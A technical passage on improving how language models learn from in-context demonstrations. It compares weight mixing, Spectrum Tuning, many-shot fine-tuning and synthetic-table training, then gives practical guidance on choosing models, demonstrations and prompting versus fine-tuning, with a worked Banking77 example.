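Anyone with access to a model's weights can also make a version between the base and tuned models, or tune the base model differently. The method that takes the least compute averages the two sets of weights and needs no training. Other methods train the model on sequences of solved examples, sometimes with more than a thousand in each. All these methods improved some aspect of how models use demonstrations in published tests, but they differ in how much instruction following they preserve.

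### Mixing the weights of the two versions

Each weight in a base model normally has a counterpart in the instruct version. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, treated the difference between the two as the effect of tuning and added only a fraction of it, λ, to the base model:

$$W_\lambda = W_{\text{base}} + \lambda \, (W_{\text{instruct}} - W_{\text{base}}), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

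Setting λ to 0 gives the base model and setting it to 1 gives the instruct model. Suppose one weight is 0.40 in the base model and 0.48 in the instruct model. With λ at five eighths, the mixture's weight is

$$0.40 + 0.625 \times (0.48 - 0.40) = 0.45$$

The same λ applies to every weight. A network's output is not proportional to its weights, so a mixture is not guaranteed to perform between the two versions, let alone better than both.

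İrsoy and colleagues tried λ in steps of one eighth on 18 models. Their few-shot score averages results on 21 datasets, including exam questions, reading comprehension and financial news. They also measured instruction following with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares a model's replies to open-ended requests with an older GPT-4's replies. The last column shows how far the best few-shot mixture's win rate fell below the instruct model's, in percentage points.

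| Model | Base | Instruct | Best mixture | λ of best mixture | Loss in win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 5/8 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | 0.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 2/8 | 6.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 6/8 | 1.6 |
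| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 0 | not measured |

All 18 models got their best few-shot score with less than full tuning. That score was 0.4 to 5.3 points above the instruct model's, but at most 2.5 points above the better of the two released versions. For Mixtral 8x22B, the base model scored best.

These gains are probably a little too high, because İrsoy and colleagues chose λ on the same questions they used to report results. With seven mixtures and only two released versions to choose from, a mixture would often score best by luck. But 11 of the 18 models did best with λ at 4/8 or 5/8, compared with about four expected by chance, so the benefit is probably real.

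It is less clear that the mixtures learn more from demonstrations. İrsoy and colleagues suggest that tuning makes models forget some of what they learned in pretraining, or makes them too wordy. Many of the datasets required a short written answer and scored it by matching words or numbers, so a correct answer inside a long reply could lose points. The published prompt templates were also plain text, which suits a base model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the form of the answers.

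The base and instruct versions each won nine times, but the instruct version won in most of the newer releases. The base version was ahead for all four Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and the instruct version for all five models from Llama 3.1 to 3.3. For Mistral 7B, the base version led by 3.3 points in v0.1, and the instruct version led by 1.8 points in v0.3. One possible reason is that developers now do something similar to mixing themselves. İrsoy and colleagues note that Meta averaged checkpoints when making Llama 3.3, and mixing improved on its instruct version by much less than on Llama 2 70B's.

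A larger λ can keep most of the instruction following. With λ at five eighths, Llama 2 70B scored 5.9% higher than its instruct version on the few-shot datasets, and its win rate fell by at most a relative 1%. Llama 3.3 70B gained 1.7% at six eighths, with the same limit on the drop in win rate. Larger models generally tolerated the change better than small ones.

None of this is evidence about many-shot prompts, because 12 of the 21 datasets came with a single demonstration and none with more than 20. Someone who wants to sort bank questions would have to try each λ with the full-length prompt, on questions kept out of the final test.

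### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen and colleagues responded to the loss of steerability in tuned models with a different kind of post-training, which they call Spectrum Tuning. It starts from the base model and uses the training part of their Spectrum Suite collection. Training works as follows:

1. Pick a task and put several of its examples in random order.
2. Write a description of the task before them, but leave it out of one sequence in five.
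3. Have the model predict each output from everything before it.
4. Calculate the loss on the outputs and the markers that end them, ignoring the description and the inputs. If there is no description, ignore the first output too, because little in the prompt identifies the task yet.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss, and go through the data only once.

For a description *z* and *n* examples, the loss is

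$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid z, x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{j-1}, y_{j-1}, x_j)$$

This sum includes every answer in each sequence, whereas MetaICL counted only the last. To predict a viewer's first film rating, the model can use only the description and the film, so it does best by spreading its probability over the ratings people might give. To predict the tenth, it does better if it uses the previous nine. Training on the data only once keeps the model from memorising particular answers, which would make it overconfident.

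The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B did on the five multiple-choice tasks that Sorensen and colleagues kept out of training.

| Task | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: tuned | Accuracy: Spectrum | Loss: base | Loss: tuned | Loss: Spectrum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World Values Survey | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% | 1.57 | 1.76 | 1.42 |
| Number game | 62.5% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
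| Opinions of UK residents | 20.2% | 19.0% | 20.8% | 2.58 | 2.74 | 1.99 |
| Preferences between chatbot replies | 36.0% | 39.5% | 38.9% | 1.76 | 1.77 | 1.39 |
| Simulated flight preferences | 42.0% | 40.2% | 33.4% | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

Spectrum Tuning improved the models' probabilities more than their accuracy. Across Llama, Gemma and Qwen, loss on these tasks was lower than the base model's in 14 of 15 comparisons. Accuracy was clearly better in three, clearly worse in two and about the same in ten. On free-text tasks, there was no clear difference from the base model in 28 of 33 comparisons.

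Accuracy on flight preferences may have fallen because of too little training. The training set had about 38,800 sequences, and each update used 2,048 of them, so the weights changed only about 19 times. When Sorensen and colleagues used a quarter as many sequences per update, Llama's accuracy on this task was 40.9%.

If invalid labels held back the base Llama on Banking77, as suspected, Spectrum Tuning might help. Given only a description and a question, the base models put about half of their probability on permitted answers. After Spectrum Tuning, this rose to more than 90%, nearly as much as for the ordinary tuned models. However, these tasks had at most seven permitted answers, and the training sequences were only 1,024 tokens long, so the benefit may not extend to 77 labels and thousands of demonstrations.

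Spectrum-tuned models follow instructions poorly because the method starts from a base model, which has little of that ability. On IFEval, which tests whether replies obey explicit instructions, the Spectrum-tuned Llama scored 37.7%, compared with 29.6% for the base model and 79.3% for the ordinary tuned one. Sorensen and colleagues also applied the training to the ordinary tuned models, which cut their loss on multiple-choice tasks from 2.62 times that of the standard Spectrum-tuned models to 1.08 times. This would be the natural way to get one model that follows both demonstrations and instructions, but they did not report how well these versions still followed instructions.

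Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, used an early version of Spectrum Tuning in a competition on annotator disagreement. The two tasks were to predict one person's ratings and to predict the distribution of a group's ratings. They applied the method to the base version of Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned the result on each competition dataset, and included roughly 16 to 35 of a person's earlier ratings in a typical prompt. Their system came first overall on both tasks.

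The win is weak evidence for Spectrum Tuning itself. When Sorensen and Choi left it out, results became significantly worse on only one of the four datasets, where the error rate in judging irony rose from 28.9% to 30.3%. Cutting the prompt to a single earlier rating made results significantly worse in seven of eight comparisons. Most of the system's success therefore came from the demonstrations and, on the two larger datasets, from fine-tuning on the competition's own data.

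### Training with as many examples as fit

*You Only Fine-tune Once* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trained Mistral 7B v0.3 on much longer sequences. Each sequence filled the model's 32,000-token window with examples from one dataset, from about 20 long examples to about 1,500 short ones. The training data covered classification, inference, question answering and summarisation. As in Spectrum Tuning, every answer in the sequence counted towards the loss.

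This greatly reduces the number of tokens needed to train on long sequences. A sequence of 200 examples trains the model to answer with every number of demonstrations from 0 to 199 in one pass. He and colleagues estimate that their training took 2.2 billion tokens, and that separate sequences for each number of demonstrations would have taken 237 billion.

Banking77 and Clinic-150 were not in the training data. The table shows the best accuracy each version reached on them with any number of demonstrations that fit.

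| Training | Banking77 | Clinic-150 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 55.8% | 90.8% |
| Other datasets, no demonstrations in the prompt | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| Other datasets, five demonstrations | 87.2% | 96.1% |
| Other datasets, as many as fit, loss on the last answer | 88.4% | 96.8% |
| Other datasets, as many as fit, loss on every answer | 89.8% | 97.5% |
| The test dataset's own training questions | 91.2% | 97.8% |

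On Banking77, many-shot training raised accuracy by 34 points, but training without demonstrations raised it by 28, so only about 6 points can be credited to practice with demonstrations. The untrained Mistral got 90.8% on Clinic-150, which has almost twice as many labels, so it evidently could use demonstrations, and something specific to Banking77 lowered its accuracy there. The most likely obstacle is the wording of the labels, since training on short, exact answers would help with that with or without demonstrations in the prompts.

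The Clinic-150 results are better evidence that training with demonstrations itself helps. Training without demonstrations lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, while many-shot training raised it by 6.7. Training with just five demonstrations produced most of that gain, and the very long sequences added only 1.4 points.

The training carried over less well to short prompts for an unfamiliar kind of task. He and colleagues removed all the classification datasets from training and tested the model on the same two intent datasets. It did worse than the model without this training when given fewer than about 200 demonstrations and better when given more, reaching 88.0% on Banking77. They do not say whether they started from the base or instruct version of Mistral, and they did not test instruction following, so the study can't show whether an instruction-tuned model would still follow instructions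 after this training.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *More is not always better*, address a different problem, which is that accuracy tends to level off and then fall as prompts go from a few demonstrations to many. They attribute this to the usual training objective and to noise from the extra demonstrations, and they change how much weight the demonstrations get in training. They report significant improvements on 50 tasks with 1 to 350 demonstrations, including on tasks unlike those in training.

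### Practice on artificial tables

*MachineLearningLM*, which started from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, is the clearest case of a tuned model learning more from each added demonstration. For each synthetic training task, a program generated a table of numbers from a random causal network and divided one variable into 2 to 10 classes. The prompt listed some rows with their classes and 50 without, and the model had to predict the missing classes.

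Many random tasks are nearly impossible to learn from a few rows, and the developers found that training on them directly could fail. They therefore used a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to filter out tasks on which the forest did no better than chance. For the first million of about three million tasks, they also kept only the test rows that the forest classified correctly.

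They then tested the model on real tables from areas such as finance, biology and healthcare, leaving out the column names so that general knowledge would be little help.

| Demonstrations | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | After training | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 51.8% | 58.4% | 59.1% |
| 32 | 55.6% | 66.7% | 68.0% |
| 128 | 58.6% | 72.0% | 74.3% |
| 512 | 60.1% | 75.3% | 77.7% |

From 8 to 512 demonstrations, the original Qwen gained 8.3 points and the trained version gained 16.9, so the trained version's lead grew from 6.6 points to 15.2. Better formatting could explain the lead at 8 demonstrations, but it is a poor explanation for the growth, because the required answer format was the same regardless of the number of demonstrations.

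The training barely reduced the model's general knowledge. Its accuracy on the MMLU exam questions, tested without demonstrations, fell from 73.8% to 73.2%. The developers did not test instruction following separately. The new skill was limited to tasks like those in training. The model did much worse than the random forest on tables with more than ten classes, such as one with 26 letters, so there is little reason to expect it to help with 77 intents. On one currency-forecasting table with 512 demonstrations, it scored 49.6%, below the original Qwen's 54.5%.

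### Requirements and costs

The costs below are in hours on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, calculated from the published training times and numbers of processors.

| Method | What it needs | Training cost | Signs of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight mixing | both versions of the model, with matching vocabularies | none, but one test run for each λ | the best score comes from a released version, or replies to ordinary requests get worse |
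| Spectrum Tuning | the base model, the tuned model's values for the format markers, and many tasks with several outputs each | about 64 hours for Llama 3.1 8B | loss improves while accuracy falls, or the model ignores explicit instructions |
| Many-shot fine-tuning | a long context window and about 30 labelled datasets of several kinds | about 560 hours | short prompts work less well than before training |
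| MachineLearningLM | a tuned model and a program that generates tables | about 12,000 hours | accuracy stops rising with more rows, or trails a random forest given the same ones |

When Sorensen and colleagues gave the format markers random starting values, average accuracy on the multiple-choice tasks fell by 13% and loss rose by 44%. Mixing the weights of a base model and its instruct version raises a similar problem if the instruct version has tokens that the base model lacks. İrsoy and colleagues had this problem with Mixtral 8x22B and kept the instruct model's values for those tokens.

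Training a model for many-shot prompts also takes much longer than ordinary fine-tuning for anyone with only one task. He and colleagues put ordinary fine-tuning at about an hour per task and their own method at about 70 hours on the same machine. Ordinary fine-tuning also scored slightly higher on Banking77, 91.2% against 89.8%. By their figures, the long training run saves time only after about 70 tasks, and each task still needs a long prompt whenever the model is used.

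## Choosing a model and a prompt for adaptation by demonstrations

Many people who adapt a model by prompting cannot choose a base version because the developer does not offer one. When both base and instruction-tuned versions are available, the better choice depends mainly on the task. For tasks with fixed labels, which demonstrations are used can matter more than how many.

### Which models have a base version

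Several of the leading open model families of late 2026 include base models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists both pretrained and instruction-tuned variants of Gemma 4, with context windows of up to 256,000 tokens. DeepSeek offers DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base for download, with a context window of a million tokens. The larger V4-Pro also has a base version. *Create README.md*, by the Hugging Face user kartik1911, proposes a description for it.

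Alibaba's Qwen team describes Qwen3.5-2B-Base as pretrained only and lists in-context learning among its intended uses. Like Olmo 3's base models, the Qwen3.5 base models may still have been trained on instruction data. One Qwen3.5-9B-Base user who needed a clean starting point asked the developers about this on Hugging Face. Qwen's release notes don't mention base versions of the newer Qwen3.6 or Qwen3.8, but they don't mention the Qwen3.5 base models either, so the omission is weak evidence that no newer base versions exist.

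Moonshot AI released a base version of its earlier model, *Kimi K2 Base*. It is unclear whether it has done the same for *Kimi K3*, which has open weights and a million-token context window. Either way, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it too large for most organisations to run.

Closed providers offer far fewer base models. OpenAI used to sell access to two, babbage-002 and davinci-002. OpenAI's *davinci-002* says that they were not trained to follow instructions and directs most customers to tuned models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set their shutdown for 28 September 2026 and recommended tuned replacements. OpenAI had already announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it did not plan to release new models through its Completions API, the plain-text interface that suits base models. Anthropic and Google appear to offer Claude and Gemini only in tuned form.

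Fine-tuning a closed model is also becoming harder. OpenAI stopped offering self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. Most customers will then have to adapt OpenAI models by changing the prompt.

### Fixed labels: how many demonstrations, and which

An instruction-tuned model is the natural first choice for sorting texts into fixed categories, since the tuned Llama 3.1 8B outperformed its base version in both direct comparisons with long prompts.

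Upasani and colleagues describe the tuned model's accuracy on Banking77 as levelling off at 50 to 70 shots per class, with most of the gain coming from the first 385 demonstrations. Longer prompts did not fit in the context window, so the effect of using more than 70 shots per class is unknown. The researchers suggest that once the demonstrations have identified the task, further ones mostly repeat the same information.

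Accuracy also varied by 2 to 3 points between runs. Upasani and colleagues attribute this to the order of the demonstrations, but each run also used a different selection of them.

They then compared random demonstrations with ones similar to the test question. A small embedding model converted each question into a list of 384 numbers, so that questions with similar meanings got similar lists. A program then picked the demonstrations whose lists were closest to the test question's. The table shows accuracy for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

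| Choice of demonstrations | 77 demonstrations | 5,390 demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 68% | 82.3% |
| Random, equal numbers per label | not reported | 45.2% |
| Nearest, equal numbers per label | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Nearest, any label | best of all settings; no figure in the text | lower than with equal numbers per label |

A prompt with 77 demonstrations, the nearest example of each label, did slightly better than one with 5,390 random demonstrations, which was about 70 times as long. Choosing the 77 nearest examples regardless of label did even better.

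Upasani and colleagues conclude that relevance helps in short prompts and variety helps in long ones, but variety probably doesn't explain the results for the longest prompts. If the demonstrations came from the 10,003 training questions, each of these prompts contained more than half of those questions, so two prompts would typically share more than half their examples. The remaining examples seem unlikely to cause differences of 15 to 37 points. The arrangement of the demonstrations is a more likely cause, because grouping examples by label greatly hurt performance in other studies.

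Bertsch and colleagues saw almost no decline when they used a keyword search to pick the demonstrations. The 80K version of Llama 2 scored 94.0% at its best and 93.0% with the most demonstrations. Shuffling the selected examples made no significant difference. When the search ran out of matches, it filled the remaining space with random examples, so the long prompts contained both similar and varied questions.

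A short test can show whether selection is worth the trouble. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, removed the tenth of the demonstrations most similar to each question, and separately the tenth least similar. They then calculated

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{score without the least similar tenth}}{\text{score without the most similar tenth}}$$

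and averaged it over seven prompt lengths from 1K to 64K tokens. If a model scores 80% in one case and 64% in the other, the ratio is 1.25, which means that it depends heavily on similar examples. A ratio near 1 means that similarity hardly matters.

The ratio was well above 1 for Banking77 and most other classification tasks, and near 1 for mathematics and summarisation. On Banking77 and Clinic-150, two tuned models with about 70 billion parameters did nearly as well with only the most similar tenth of the demonstrations as with the full list. Bertsch and colleagues had reached the same conclusion mostly from base models, so both base and tuned models rely on similar examples.

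### Larger models and very long prompts

A larger model can make a long prompt unnecessary. In Upasani and colleagues' tests on Banking77, Llama 3.3 70B beat the 8B model with small and moderate numbers of demonstrations. The 8B model caught up as prompts grew, and the 70B model's accuracy dropped at the largest prompt size.

Upasani and colleagues attribute the drop to "over-conditioning", meaning that the demonstrations influence the model too strongly. The results of Zou and colleagues suggest that the length of the prompt was the problem. Their scores for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 78.5 to 65.6 between 64K and 128K tokens on tasks that depend on similar examples. On the other tasks, mostly mathematics and reasoning, they fell from 54.4 to 18.6, and the model often got stuck repeating itself. Qwen2 72B scored about the same at both lengths, although too many demonstrations should have harmed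 it too.

Zou and colleagues suspect that Meta did too little fine-tuning on very long texts, since Meta's long training examples averaged about 38,000 tokens. They ran compressed versions of the large models, which might have exaggerated the drop. Even so, anyone using a tuned Llama model should test it with the context window half full before filling it.

### Extraction and other tasks with short answers

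Upasani and colleagues also gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 demonstrations of eight other tasks. Translation is scored by overlap with a human translation, DROP by F1, and the rest by accuracy.

| Task | Baseline | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA (extracting facts from regulatory documents) | 39.65 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| SWDE (extracting facts from web pages) | 74.17 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
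| DROP (reading with counting and arithmetic) | 10.8 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 38.82 | 93.72 | 93.48 | 93.45 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.56 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.99 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| English to German | 34.51 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |
| German to English | 44.76 | 46.3 | 46.9 | 47.0 |

On FDA, four demonstrations provided 94% of the total gain. DROP was the only task that improved more after the fourth demonstration than before it. Most of these tasks therefore need only a handful of examples, though the results don't show what hundreds would do.

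Four examples raised the score of an instruction-tuned model with 70 billion parameters from 39% to 94% on the science questions in ARC-Challenge. The model must already have known most of the answers, so the examples most likely showed it how to write them. Instruction tuning had not removed the need for this, even in a model of that size.

GPQA scores barely changed because the questions require scientific knowledge that examples of other questions don't supply. If the test used GPQA's 198-question Diamond subset, as another experiment in the paper did, the standard error is about 3.6 points, so none of the differences in that row is meaningful.

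### Open-ended writing and imitation

For open-ended writing, a tuned model with a few examples is the better starting point. Tuned models still outperformed prompted base models in Zhao and colleagues' tests of assistant-style replies. The translation scores above rose by less than a point after four demonstrations, and Zou and colleagues found that summaries kept improving with more examples, though each added example helped less. Translation into a language with little pretraining text is an exception, as Gemini's large gains in Bemba showed.

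The case for a base model is strongest when the task is to imitate a particular person, or a population whose answers vary, because tuned models often assigned too little probability to answers that people actually chose. A survey researcher who wants the distribution of opinions, not just the most common answer, should therefore try a base model first and compare loss as well as accuracy. The evidence comes from fairly short prompts, so the pilot should include longer ones.

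### Multi-step reasoning

For mathematics and similar problems, developers often include the solution steps in each demonstration. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung and colleagues tested prompts with up to 128 such demonstrations. They used four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen2.5 models without a reasoning mode, as well as models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1.

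All the models got better at sorting short texts as demonstrations increased. On reasoning tasks, the models without a reasoning mode, including Llama 3.3 70B, were unstable and often got worse. Upasani and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave that model worked solutions to GPQA questions, with accuracy rising up to four examples, then levelling off and falling.

Chung and colleagues report that reasoning models improved. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with worked solutions from the datasets. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to check their method for ordering examples.

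| Task | Model | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometry | Qwen3 14B | 66.18% | 65.76% | 65.14% | 73.07% |
| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | 75.99% | 74.74% | 75.37% | 75.78% |
| Number theory | Qwen3 14B | 86.67% | 87.96% | 86.30% | 90.93% |
| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | 89.63% | 91.11% | 88.56% | 91.48% |
| Questions on detective novels | Qwen3 14B | 75.97% | 74.03% | 70.78% | 72.73% |
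| Questions on detective novels | GPT-5.2 | 80.52% | 82.47% | 83.77% | 85.71% |

Qwen3's gain in geometry came entirely from the last step, and GPT-5.2 did not improve there. The percentages are consistent with a geometry test of 479 questions, so the rise from 66.18% to 73.07% would be 33 more correct answers, or about 2.3 standard errors. The detective test seems to have had 154 questions, so Qwen3's decline there is only five fewer correct answers. The strongest evidence of improvement is in number theory, where Chung and colleagues repeated the test with another set of examples in five orders. Qwen3 14B rose from 86.3% to 91.2%, with a standard deviation of less than 1 point.

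It is less clear that the models learned from the solutions. Chung and colleagues kept every question and final answer in the geometry prompt but replaced every solution with the first example's. From 16 to 128 examples, Qwen3 8B gained 9.4 points with the right solutions and 8.1 with the copied one. Qwen3 14B gained 6.9 and 3.6. Most of the smaller model's gain, and about half of the larger one's, therefore did not depend on having the right solutions, though the researchers treat the difference as evidence that models absorb the procedures.

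They also switched off the reasoning mode with 128 examples in the prompt, and Qwen3 14B's accuracy in geometry fell from 73.07% to 65.76%. They did not report the same comparison with 16 examples, where reasoning might have raised accuracy by as much, so this doesn't show that reasoning made the examples more useful.

The results suggest that instruction tuning alone doesn't determine how well a model uses examples, and that later training for reasoning may matter too. But Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 also differ in their pretraining, and the study included no base models.

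In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek recommended describing the problem directly and giving no examples, because few-shot prompts had consistently lowered the model's scores. Chung and colleagues, however, found that R1 improved as they added worked solutions. These findings could both be right, because the scores in Chung and colleagues' tables begin at 16 examples, and a model can improve from there without ever scoring higher than it would with no examples. Anyone using a reasoning model should therefore test a prompt without examples first.

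If examples do help, it is worth having the model write the solutions itself. In geometry, with 16 examples, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.6% with the dataset's solutions and 35.6% with its own, even though Chung and colleagues deliberately chose solutions of its own that had wrong final answers. In number theory, with 128 examples, Qwen3 14B scored 91.2% with the dataset's solutions and 94.4% with its own first attempts. Chung and colleagues suggest that models follow solutions in their own style more easily.

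Choosing examples similar to the question works well for bank queries but hurt performance on reasoning tasks. Two questions about right-angled triangles can look alike but need different methods, and the model may copy the wrong one. The order of the examples can also matter. Chung and colleagues arranged them so that the subject changed gradually, which raised GPT-5.2's geometry score by 5.4 points with 64 examples but made little difference in number theory.

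### A starting point for each kind of task

| Task | Model to try first | Demonstrations to try | Main check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many fixed labels | tuned | the nearest example of each label, then longer random lists | share of invalid labels |
| Extraction or short answers | tuned | 4, then 16 to 32 | whether the form of the answer is right |
| Open-ended writing | tuned | a few good ones | ratings by people who know the task |
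| Imitating a person or population | base | as many past answers as fit | loss as well as accuracy |
| Multi-step reasoning | reasoning model | none, then 16 to 128 of its own solutions | whether no examples works better |

These are only starting points. If a base version is available, a pilot can include it at little extra cost.

### Prompting or fine-tuning

Suppose the bank has the 10,003 training questions in Banking77 and receives 10,000 new questions a day. A question with its label takes about 24 tokens in Llama's format. The table gives rough daily token counts, excluding the instruction. The accuracy figures come from different models, so small differences between them mean little.

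| Method | Tokens processed per day | Published accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,390 random demonstrations, processed afresh for each question | 1.3 billion | 82.3%, Llama 3.1 8B |
| The same list, processed once and stored | 0.4 million | 82.3%, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Nearest example of each label | 19 million | 83.4%, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Fine-tuned model, no demonstrations | 0.2 million | 91.2%, Mistral 7B; 93.7%, BERT |

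Storing the processed list avoids most of the processing, but the model must still attend to all 5,390 demonstrations for every new token, which Bertsch and colleagues note takes a lot of computation. The nearest examples differ for each question, so the bank can't store them in the same way.

Fine-tuning takes less computation than answering 20 questions with the longest prompt. Three passes through the training questions come to about 720,000 tokens, and training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so the total is equivalent to reading about 2.2 million tokens. Preparing the training run and hosting the model are likely to cost more than the computation.

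With few labelled examples, prompting and fine-tuning perform more similarly. Bertsch and colleagues found that prompting generally beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources by training only a small number of added weights. Full fine-tuning did best on most of their datasets, but only with far more examples than fit in a prompt. On Clinic-150, neither form of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples. But a fine-tuned BERT reached 83.4% on Banking77 with ten examples per intent, so a small fine-tuned classifier is worth testing even with limited data.

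Prompting makes more sense when the labels change often, when there are few questions to answer, or when the provider doesn't allow fine-tuning. It also lets one model serve many tasks, and Bertsch and colleagues point out that hosting a separate fine-tuned model for each can cost more.

### A worked example with 77 labels

Suppose the bank revises its labels every month, needs at least 80% accuracy, and would rather not retrain a model each time. A bank starting today might run a pilot comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 31B, but this example uses the published scores for Llama 3.1 8B in place of pilot results.

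1. The bank sets aside 500 of the 3,080 test questions for the pilot and keeps the other 2,580 for a final check.
2. It finds a good format for each version, following the fair-comparison protocol, and restricts both to the permitted labels.
3. It runs both versions with 0, 77, 154, 308, 385 and 3,850 random demonstrations in mixed order, and averages several draws.
4. It accepts a longer prompt only if accuracy rises by at least 2 points for each doubling of the number of demonstrations.
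5. It compares the prompt it has chosen with one containing the nearest example of each label.
6. It tests the winner once on the 2,580 remaining questions.

Going from 77 to 154 demonstrations raises the tuned model's accuracy by 5.3 points, and going to 308 adds another 3.3. Accuracy reaches 78.2% at 385. Going from 385 to 3,850 adds only 2.6 points, or about 0.8 per doubling. The bank therefore stops at 385, slightly short of its target.

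The same rule would be misleading for the base model, which was still near chance at 385 demonstrations but reached 33.9% at 3,850. The pilot therefore includes one long prompt for every candidate, even if the short ones show no progress. The published test apparently did not restrict the model's output, so the bank's own result could be much higher. The two versions cost the same to run, so the base model would be worth choosing only if it did clearly better than the tuned one, and the published scores give no reason to expect that.

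The tuned model reaches 83.4% with 77 demonstrations, the nearest example of each label. If the final check gives the same figure, the 95% confidence interval would be about 82.0% to 84.8%, safely above the target. The bank should choose the tuned model with this prompt, which takes about 1,900 tokens per question. It can also try the 77 nearest examples regardless of label, since that was Upasani and colleagues' best setting. When a label changes, the bank only has to update its collection of examples.
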